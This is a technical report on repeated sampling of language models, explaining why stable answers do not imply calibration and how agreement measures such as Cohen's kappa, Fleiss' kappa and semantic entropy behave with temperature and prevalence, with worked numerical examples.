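# Self-consistency and calibration in language models: why stable sampled answers can mask uncertainty

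## What repeated answers show and what calibration requires

A large language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. To write an answer, the software around the model picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers often run the same prompt several times independently and compare the answers. This is called repeated sampling, and the degree to which the answers match is the model's self-consistency.

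A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten appears confident. Whether that confidence can be trusted depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. People easily confuse consistency with calibration because a repeated answer looks like a confident one.

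### How one answer comes out of many possible ones

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support program has four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. To sample, the software divides the interval from 0 to 1 into four stretches of those lengths, generates a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number.

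Temperature, the setting that controls how random this choice is, comes in before the draw. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With the same underlying scores, the probability of the order lookup rises from 0.637 to 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5 and drops to 0.453 at a temperature of 2. If that one token were the whole answer, an average of almost nine in ten runs would give it at the lower temperature, and four or five in ten at the higher one. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so most software instead picks the most likely token each time, which is called greedy decoding. The order lookup would then appear in every run, despite its original probability of 64%.

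Most answers are many tokens long, and the model computes the scores for each next token from the text so far, including the tokens already chosen. A different draw near the start can therefore change the rest of the answer.

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it should give identical outputs, but often it doesn't. In tests reported in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini produced different outputs at temperature zero roughly a quarter of the time, and Meta's llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time. The usual explanation is that computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. But rounding alone does not make a computation vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a test that repeats one matrix multiplication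 a thousand times on a graphics chip and gets the same bits every time. The order of addition can change because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and a different batch size can mean a different order. The lab's main finding, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that the batch size changes from moment to moment with the load on the server.

The resulting differences are tiny, and they change the output only when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this effect especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

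A report that a model always gives the same answer means little unless it states the sampling temperature, which users can't always set. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts sampling parameters, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

### Two meanings of "self-consistency"

The term has a second, better-known use. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave the name to a method for improving answers. They prompt a model to reason step by step, sample many lines of reasoning instead of the single one produced by greedy decoding, and keep the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. One of their examples asks for the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding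 gave 40 miles, while sampled lines of reasoning reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

This report calls that method majority voting and uses "self-consistency" for the property. The distinction matters because majority voting depends on samples that differ. If all 40 samples gave the same answer, the vote would return that answer too, so a perfectly self-consistent model gains nothing from voting. A gain from voting also doesn't show that the underlying model is coherent, as the research overview *Self-Consistency & Contradiction* cautions. The same samples can be used either for voting or for measuring self-consistency. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses the set-up from Wang and colleagues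 without the vote, to measure how stable the outputs are.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "self-consistency" for a broader property, consistency across answers to related inputs, such as paraphrases of a question or the same question from users with different opinions. A model could give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another. Here, the term refers only to consistency across many runs of one prompt.

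Its simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of samples that match the most common answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, writes it as

$$C = \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of samples and $n_{\text{maj}}$ the number that gave the majority answer. It looks like a probability, and there are reasons to be careful with it. Ten samples allow only steps of 0.1. The lowest possible value also depends on the question: with four options to choose from, some option must take at least a quarter of the samples, while a competition problem whose answer is any integer from 0 to 999 has almost no floor. (Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for chance agreement, addresses a related problem.) For these reasons Ding treats the agreement rate as a score to audit and makes no assumption that 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

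Counting free-form answers requires grouping those that mean the same thing, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had a second model reduce each response to a short standard answer, then calculated the share of responses that gave the most common one.

### Calibration belongs to a score

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that among all answers a predictor gives with confidence $p$, the proportion that are correct should also be $p$. The definition applies to a set of predictions rather than to any single one. To check calibration, an evaluator needs a confidence score for each question and a judgment of whether the answer was correct.

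The test usually determines whether an answer is correct, but the confidence score is harder to settle because a language model has several: the probability of the tokens in the answer, the confidence it states as a number or phrase when asked how sure it is, the hedges and refusals in its text, and the agreement rate across repeated answers. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly calibrated on another, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it names the score.

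Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, show how far the scores can diverge. They tested a small Llama model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and it got about half of them right. Its stated confidence averaged 68%, which was too high, while a score based on the average similarity among five sampled answers came to 38%, which was too low.

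The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $B_m$ the set of answers in bin $m$. The best possible score is zero. The score depends somewhat on where the evaluator sets the bin boundaries. A more serious weakness is that a model can score zero by giving every answer the same confidence, as long as that confidence equals its overall accuracy. Such a model is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

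Discrimination, which is missing there, is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. Ties count half, so a constant score gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Only the ranking matters, so halving every confidence would not change AUROC but could make the ECE much worse. The choice of score makes a large difference here too. On 100 TriviaQA questions, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the stated confidence of two models, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further samples.

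The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Giving every answer a confidence equal to overall accuracy brings the ECE to zero, but not this score.

### Two models and a hundred questions

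Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times each. Model A gives the same answer to a given question in all ten runs and is right on 60 questions. For every question, Model B's most common answer appears in six of the ten runs, and that answer is right on 60 questions.

When the agreement rate is used as the confidence score, Model A has a confidence of 1.00 on every question, so all its answers fall in one bin. Its accuracy is 0.60, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40. Model B has a confidence of 0.60 on every question and an accuracy of 0.60, so its ECE is 0.

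If Model A writes "60% confident" beside each answer and we use that as the score, the ECE falls to 0, though the answers and their stability stay the same. It would do better to write 90% on the 50 questions where it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, where it gets 15 right.

| Model and score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, agreement rate (always 1.0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
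| B, agreement rate (always 0.6) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| A, stated confidence (always 60%) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| A, stated confidence (90% or 30%) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Stability and calibration are therefore independent in most cases. Model A is always stable, but whether it is calibrated depends on which confidence score is used. Model B is unstable but calibrated, and it would become miscalibrated if it reported 95% confidence in every answer. The two are linked when the confidence score is the agreement rate itself. A model whose answers never vary then has a confidence score of 100% on every question, so it is calibrated only if it is always right.

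The middle rows show what *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a degenerate case, in which ECE is perfect but ranking is no better than chance. A user of Model B learns that six in ten answers are correct, but not which six. Only the last row would help the user decide which answers to check.

Model B's perfect score also holds only for its majority answers. On the 60 questions where the majority is right, a single sample is right six times in ten. On the other 40 it is right at most four times in ten, because six in ten samples give the wrong majority answer. Overall, a single sample is right between 36% and 52% of the time, so a confidence of 0.6 in it would be too high. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, formalise a related distinction between confidence in one particular response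 and confidence that the model would answer the question correctly across samples. They prove that the expected Brier scores for the two differ by exactly the variance of correctness from sample to sample. For Model A that variance is zero, so the two scores are equal. The second kind of confidence also has to meet a stricter standard than ordinary calibration, because it must match the model's success rate on each question. Model A's flat 60% is wrong on every question by that standard, since its real success rate on any given question is either 0 or 100%.

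Behavior close to Model A's also occurs outside arithmetic. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that three language models, asked to select genes from experimental data by a statistical threshold, returned nearly identical lists run after run. Some of those stable lists had little or no overlap with the output of DESeq2, a standard statistical tool for this job.

### Why a stable answer is not a fault

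Uncertainty is not a reason for Model A to vary its answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks one of two outcomes has a 55% chance and must name one. The sensible policy is to name the likelier outcome every time. If the 55% is accurate, the forecaster will be right 55% of the time. Naming the likelier outcome on only 55% of occasions and the other on 45% would show the uncertainty but reduce accuracy to 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. Greedy decoding of a one-token answer follows the policy of always naming the likelier outcome, and so does majority voting with enough samples.

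The first forecaster could add "but it's close" without losing anything. The uncertainty is lost only if nothing else in the output expresses it, which happens easily with language models. The token probabilities may still reflect the 55%, but as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, users and downstream automated systems see only the generated text. They also cite the observation that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than admitting doubt. If a model always picks its most likely answer to a multiple-choice question and returns only the letter, a program reading that letter cannot distinguish a 55% probability from a 99% one, however many times it repeats the question.

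## How Cohen's kappa measures agreement between runs

The agreement rate describes one question at a time. Researchers who use a language model to label data, such as sorting a few thousand comments into "toxic" and "not toxic", usually want one number for the whole job. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items that get the same label in two runs. But some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an invented example in which one observer answers "no" on 80 of 100 items and another answers "no" on all 100. The two agree on 80 items, even though the second observer gives the same answer regardless of what the item contains.

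Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were independent. Multiplying each label's share in the first set by its share in the second and adding the products gives $p_e$. For Bland's two observers, that is 0.8 × 1 for "no" plus 0.2 × 0 for "yes", or 0.8. This equals $p_o$, so kappa is 0. The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, so complete agreement gives a kappa of 1. A negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

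### From two raters to two runs

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories. Statisticians also apply it to one person on two occasions, since the arithmetic doesn't require two different people. Bland gives the example of 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren who were asked "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?", once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. The two answers matched for 86 of them, so raw agreement was 0.915. Chance agreement was 0.572, which makes kappa 0.80. A child who lied both times counts as agreeing, just like one who told the truth both times. In an example from Guggenmoos-Holzmann, a clinician read the same 100 ultrasound scans twice and gave the same reading on 88. Chance agreement was 0.69, which makes kappa about 0.61.

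With language models, the two "raters" can be two runs of one model. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, had four AI "coders" label 40 conversation turns, one of them a blind repeat by the model that had done the original labelling. Across the six pairs of coders, kappa averaged 0.631 with ten categories and 0.716 after the researchers merged them into three. The study describes this as evidence of consistency among AI coders and says that a full study should add human coders.

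Papers use kappa for very different comparisons. A kappa of 0.9 might measure agreement between two runs of one model, two different models, or a model and a human expert. Only the last includes a judgment from outside the models, so a reported kappa means little unless the reader knows who or what the two raters were.

### How 96% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.48

Suppose a model labels 100 items "yes" or "no" in two runs, with these results:

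| | Run 2: yes | Run 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: yes | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| Run 1: no | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The runs agree on 96 items, so $p_o$ = 0.96. Each run answered "yes" on 96% of the items, so $p_e$ = 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.9232. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.9232)/(1 − 0.9232), or about 0.48.

If the model had given "yes" to half the items, with 48 shared "yes" labels, 48 shared "no" labels and the same four disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.92. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement approaches 1, the gap between chance and perfect agreement shrinks (to 0.077 in the table), and each disagreement lowers kappa more. Changing the two shared "no" labels to shared "yes" labels would leave raw agreement at 96% but push kappa slightly below zero.

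Whether this is a defect depends on what the labels are for. Run 2 repeated 94 of run 1's 96 "yes" answers, but only two of its four "no" answers. If the labels are meant to find the rare "no" items, the model's output on those items is close to a coin toss, and the kappa of 0.48 is a fairer description than the raw agreement of 0.96.

On the other hand, the effect makes kappas from different data sets hard to compare. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, considers a medical test that gives the right result for 95% of people with a condition and 95% of people without it. If 5% of the population has the condition, kappa between two applications of the test is 0.448. If half the population has it, the same formula gives 0.81. Kraemer notes that few real diagnostic procedures are more accurate than this test, so 0.448 may be close to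 the highest kappa attainable in the first population.

Some researchers report other coefficients alongside kappa for this reason. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) adds a prevalence-adjusted kappa and AC1. The prevalence-adjusted kappa depends only on raw agreement, and for two labels it equals $2p_o - 1$, or 0.92 for the table above. Gwet (2008) introduced AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, in response to what statisticians call the paradoxes of kappa. It is about 0.96 here. Both coefficients are steadier than kappa when one label dominates, but neither would reveal the problem with the "no" items.

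Raw agreement alone is even harder to interpret for rare labels. Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, had a model tag child-welfare records with the substances they mentioned. The model processed about 15,000 records twice, and agreement between runs ranged from 92.1% to 97.1% for the individual substances. Two runs that each tagged a random 2% of records would agree on 96% of all records. The study calculated kappa between the model and a human reviewer, not between the model's two runs. In that comparison, the reviewer confirmed only 35% of the model's positive labels for inhalants, a rare category.

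Kappa is undefined when both runs give "yes" to every item, because $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If one label out of 100 changes in one run, kappa is exactly 0, since raw agreement and chance agreement are then both 0.99. Kappa is uninformative in both cases because the labels barely vary between items.

A skewed table also makes kappa imprecise. Bland's formula gives a standard error of 0.26 for the kappa of the table above, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.98. This interval is rough, because the approximation needs more than about five disagreements and the table has four.

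### What kappa between runs estimates

With two human raters it can be unclear what kappa is an estimate of, since each rater has habits of their own. Repeated runs of one model are simpler. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model gives "yes" on item $i$, and suppose that the runs are independent. Two runs agree on that item if both give "yes", with probability $p_i^2$, or both give "no", with probability $(1-p_i)^2$. These add up to $1 - 2p_i(1-p_i)$. Writing $\mathrm{E}$ for the average over all items, expected raw agreement is

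$$p_o = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$$

Both runs have the same overall chance of a "yes", the average $\bar p$. Chance agreement is therefore

$$p_e = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2 = 1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $2(\mathrm{E}[p_i^2] - \bar p^2)$, which is twice the variance of $p_i$ across items. The denominator, $1 - p_e$, is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. The twos cancel:

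$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

Kraemer obtained this result for medical diagnosis, where $p_i$ is the chance that a patient receives a positive diagnosis on any one occasion. The diagnoses could come from several observers or from one observer at several times, and runs of a language model fit the second case well. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* shows that under Kraemer's model, Cohen's kappa and three related estimators are equivalent in large samples.

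The numerator is the variance across items in the chance of a "yes", $p_i$. The denominator is the largest possible variance for a given $\bar p$, which occurs only when every $p_i$ is 0 or 1. So kappa is 1 only if the model never varies its answer on any item.

Kraemer also gives a more intuitive reading of kappa, as a measure of how well the label from one run predicts the label from the next. Kappa is the chance of a "yes" after a "yes" minus the chance of a "yes" after a "no". In the table of 100 items, those chances are 94/96 and 2/4, and the difference is again 0.48.

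The formula for kappa between runs uses only the model's outputs, not the true answers. Correcting half the reference labels in a data set would therefore leave kappa unchanged.

It might seem that Kraemer's medical test contradicts this, since there a more accurate test does have a higher kappa. With $\pi$ for the share of people who have the condition, $s$ for the share of them whom the test flags and $c$ for the share of healthy people whom it clears, the formula for that case is

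$$\kappa = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}\,(s + c - 1)^2$$

Kappa is related to accuracy here only under the assumption that an error in one run doesn't make the same error more likely in the next. A sick person whom the test misses today, for example, still has a 95% chance of a correct result tomorrow. The square also removes the direction of the relationship, so a test that was wrong 95% of the time, with $s$ and $c$ both at 0.05, would have the same kappa as one that was right 95% of the time. A language model may not meet this assumption about errors. If a wrong answer to a question has a probability of 0.99, the model will repeat it in nearly every run, and that question will raise kappa if it affects kappa at all.

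### What temperature does to kappa

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with a single token, and the chance of "yes" is 0.8 on half the items and 0.2 on the other half. The average chance is 0.5, and every item is 0.3 away from it, so the variance is 0.09 and kappa is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36.

Halving the temperature squares the odds between two tokens, so 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. The probabilities move to about 0.94 and 0.06, and kappa rises to about 0.78. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the likelier answer and kappa is 1. Doubling the original temperature cuts the odds to 2 to 1 and kappa to 0.11.

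The majority answer is "yes" on the first half of the items and "no" on the second at every temperature above zero, and greedy decoding gives those same answers. Their accuracy therefore never changes. Suppose they are right on 80% of the items in each half:

| Temperature | Agreement rate, long run | Kappa | Accuracy of majority answers | Gap between agreement rate and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
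| Doubled | 0.67 | 0.11 | 80% | 0.13 |
| Original | 0.80 | 0.36 | 80% | 0 |
| Halved | 0.94 | 0.78 | 80% | 0.14 |
| Zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.20 |

At the original temperature, the agreement rate happens to be a calibrated confidence score for the majority answer. Lowering the temperature nearly triples kappa and makes that score overconfident by 20 percentage points, even though the model's weights and its ranking of the answers don't change.

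Single-run accuracy does rise, from 68% at the original temperature to 76% at half that temperature and 80% at zero, because fewer draws land on the minority answer. That is a good reason to use a low temperature when the majority answers are mostly right. When they are mostly wrong, a low temperature reduces accuracy. On a set where the majority answers are right only 40% of the time, cooling the model to zero would lower single-run accuracy from 44% to 40%, while kappa would still rise from 0.36 to 1.

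Majority voting also raises kappa. If a researcher keeps the original temperature but combines every five runs into one majority label, each label matches the long-run majority answer about 94% of the time, and kappa between two such sets of labels is again about 0.78. Researchers who report high repeatability should therefore state whether their labels came from single runs or from votes.

### One number for a whole set of items

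A kappa of 0.36 can come from very different sets of items. In the example, the model had an 80% chance of giving the likelier answer on every item. A balanced set would produce the same kappa if the model always repeated its answer on 36% of the items and chose between the two answers with equal probability on the other 64%. A researcher with the second set would want to keep the stable labels and check the others by hand, but kappa doesn't show which labels are stable. Bland makes a similar complaint about human data, that kappa is hard to interpret in terms of the precision of a single observation.

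Calculating kappa for a single item doesn't help either, because one item has only one $p_i$ and so the variance is zero. Kappa is then 0 whether the model answers "yes" in 51% of runs or 99% of them, and it is undefined if the answer never varies.

Flagging a doubtful answer requires a score for each item, such as the agreement rate or the share of pairs of runs that agree. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) used the share of agreeing pairs to measure self-consistency in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, where six models each translated 15 software requirements into logical formulas five times. Five runs make ten pairs. If four of the five formulas match, the agreement rate is 0.8, but only six of the ten pairs agree, which gives 0.6. If only three match, the agreement rate is 0.6 whether or not the other two match each other, but the share of agreeing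 pairs is 0.4 if they do and 0.3 if they don't.

### More than two runs, and near misses

Averaging that pair measure over all items is the first step in Fleiss' kappa, which handles any fixed number of runs. With $n$ runs, $n_{ij}$ of which gave item $i$ the label $j$, the share of agreeing pairs is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

The average of $P_i$ replaces $p_o$, and the sum of the squared overall label shares replaces $p_e$. Artstein and Poesio note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that, despite its name, this measure generalises Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the labels from all raters before calculating chance agreement. Cohen's version keeps separate label shares for each rater to allow for personal bias. Runs of one model with the same settings have no personal biases to separate, so pooling suits them.

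*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses both Fleiss' kappa and Cohen's kappa. Google's Gemma model scored every message in a set of group discussions three times with different random seeds, and the paper reports Fleiss' kappa across the three runs as "intra-rater reliability". It then uses Cohen's kappa to compare the consensus of those runs with the consensus of a second model, Gemini.

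Putting human and model labels into one Fleiss' kappa is riskier. The systematic-review study mentioned above did this with one human screener and three passes of the same model. These four "raters" make six pairs, three of which compare the model with itself. If a perfectly repeatable model accepts half the papers and a human accepts half by coin toss, Cohen's kappa between the two is 0. Fleiss' kappa for all four raters is 0.5, entirely because the model agrees with itself. The study also calculated kappa between the human and each separate pass, which is a better measure of whether the model agrees with the human.

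Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels, which is useful when some runs return no valid answer, and it can count a large difference between scores as worse than a small one. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), language models judged the quality of other models' output in three runs each. On the MTBench test, alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3, and even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. On another test, the researchers tried up to five runs and found no significant difference in alpha. Kraemer's model would predict this, because the quantity being estimated depends on how the language model's probabilities vary across items, and extra runs only make the estimate more precise.

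*Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) adapts kappa to two sets of ordered labels by giving partial credit for near misses. Two runs that score an essay 4 and 5 out of 6 are penalized less than two runs that score it 1 and 5. The researcher chooses the weights, and weighted kappa can be much higher than unweighted kappa for the same data.

### The labels people attach to kappa

Many papers translate kappa into words. Bland lists the two usual schemes, one by Landis and Koch from 1977 and one by Altman from 1991:

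| Scheme | Below 0 | 0 to 0.2 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.6 | Up to 0.8 | Up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Poor | Slight | Fair | Moderate | Substantial | Almost perfect |
| Altman | (no label) | Poor | Fair | Moderate | Good | Very good |

Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary. Bland prefers Altman's wording because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true, but he treats both schemes as rough guides, since how much agreement is enough depends on how the labels will be used. Any problem with kappa also affects these verbal ratings. Kraemer's medical test would get only a "moderate" rating where the condition is rare, but an "almost perfect" one where it is common. The model in the temperature example goes from "slight" to "almost perfect" as the temperature falls, even though its majority answers stay the same.

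The words are especially misleading for repeated runs because people developed them to compare human observers. Two doctors who reach "substantial" agreement have at least trained separately and each examined the case. Artstein and Poesio warn that even two human observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Two runs of one model share all their weights and differ only in the random draw and any numerical noise from the server.

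### Kappa and calibration side by side

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) measure repeatability and calibration separately. Their benchmark covers 293 runs of 48 models on nine tasks, such as tagging parts of speech in eighteenth-century letters and finding the dictionary form of Old English words. For repeatability, they calculate Cohen's kappa between pairs of runs of the same model. For calibration, they ask the model to state its confidence in each label, compare the stated confidence with the reference labels, and report the expected calibration error and the Brier score. They show a well-calibrated run, in which researchers could use the stated confidence to find labels worth checking, and an overconfident run in which this would not work.

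The reference labels are human judgments, and Tichý and colleagues suggest reading accuracy as agreement with the annotators. They found two errors and 15 debatable cases among their own reference labels for 318 clauses. Such mistakes affect accuracy and calibration but not kappa between runs.

They also tested three models at six temperatures from 0 to 2. The models classified 115 uses of the word "like" in British conversation, for instance as a filler or a way of introducing speech.

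| Model | Kappa at lower temperatures | Kappa at higher temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking | 0.77–0.80 (0 to 1) | 0 (1.5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.89–0.92 (0 to 1) | 0.74 (1.5) |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 (0 and 0.5) | 0.88 (2) |

Higher temperatures generally reduced kappa, as expected from the arithmetic, but accuracy did not fall correspondingly. Gemini's kappa fell from 1 to 0.88, while its accuracy dropped slightly and then stayed broadly stable. It was the only one of the three models to reach perfect agreement between runs, although its predictions were of lower quality. DeepSeek's median accuracy rose modestly to 82.6% between temperatures of 0 and 1, while its kappa hardly changed.

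DeepSeek's results also differ from the one-token example, where a temperature of zero guarantees a kappa of 1. DeepSeek is a reasoning model, so numerical noise probably causes some of the remaining variation.

The drops at the highest temperatures partly reflect failed responses rather than changed judgments. DeepSeek's zero at temperature 1.5 came from two runs that failed entirely, and 28 of GLM's 345 responses failed at that temperature. Most of these failures happened because the models could no longer produce the structured format the software needed to read their answers.

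## The case for reading agreement as confidence

A maths problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Someone who solves it in two different ways and gets 25 both times has good reason to trust the result, because two unrelated mistakes would rarely lead to the same number. Wang and colleagues based majority voting on this idea. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

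How strongly agreement indicates a correct answer depends on how widely the wrong answers scatter. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of getting each question in a set right, and its wrong answers spread evenly over ten possibilities. Two samples agree on the right answer with probability 0.4², or 0.16, and on a wrong one with probability 0.6²/10, or 0.036. When they agree, their answer is right 82% of the time, about twice as often as a single sample. But if every mistake leads to the same wrong answer, two samples agree on it with probability 0.36, and agreed answers are right only 31% of the time.

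The gains from majority voting were early evidence that mistakes scatter across different answers. Wang and colleagues measured a gain of almost 18 points for PaLM-540B on GSM8K. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 improved by a similar amount, from 60.1% to 78.0%. So on many questions that greedy decoding got wrong, the most common sampled answer was right.

They also compared agreement with accuracy and found the two highly correlated on GSM8K. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence, which would give a model some ability to "know when it doesn't know". The probability the model gave each complete sample was much less informative than agreement. After adjustment for length, these probabilities were so similar that weighting PaLM's votes by them gave 74.1% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for unweighted votes. These results date from 2022 and cover only one set of grade-school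 problems, using models that are now long out of date.

### Three scores from one set of samples

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three ways of turning a set of samples into a confidence score. One is the agreement rate. Another uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the samples spread over the different answers. With $p_i$ for the share of samples that gave answer $i$ and $m$ for the number of different answers, the score is

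$$\text{Ent} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i}{\log m}$$

The remaining score, FSD (first-second distance), is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the runner-up.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the differences with two distributions over ten answers. In the first, the top two answers take 50% and 49% of the samples. In the second, the top answer takes 50% and the other nine split the rest equally. The agreement rate is 0.50 for both. FSD is 0.01 for the first and 0.44 for the second, where no other answer comes close to the top one. The entropy score is 0.67 for the first and 0.22 for the second, because nearly all the samples in the first fall on two answers. Both scores add something to the agreement rate, but they rank the two cases in opposite orders, and only a comparison with correct answers can show which case deserves more confidence.

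### Semantic entropy

These scores are easy to calculate when the answer is a number. For free-form answers, the usual method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the method as sampling several answers, grouping the ones that mean the same thing, and then calculating the entropy over the groups.

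The grouping uses a second model to judge whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers belong together only if each entails the other. "She was born in Paris" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so they go into different groups. According to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), the software compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

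In the original version, the probability of a group is the total probability of all the answers that belong to it, which the software estimates from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version only counts samples, so it also works for models that return nothing but text, as *ShED-HD* (2025) points out. With $K$ samples, $|C_k|$ of them in group $k$, and $M$ groups, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formulas

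$$p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}, \qquad H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthplace ten times, and six answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Nice. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is

$$0.6 \times 0.511 + 0.3 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.90$$

If all ten answers meant Paris, the semantic entropy would be zero, however different the wording. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give log 10, or 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples.

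The next table compares this case with two others in which the leading answer also has six of ten samples. A higher number means more confidence in every column except the last, where it means less.

| Samples per answer | Agreement rate | FSD | Entropy score (Lyu and colleagues) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
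| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.23 |

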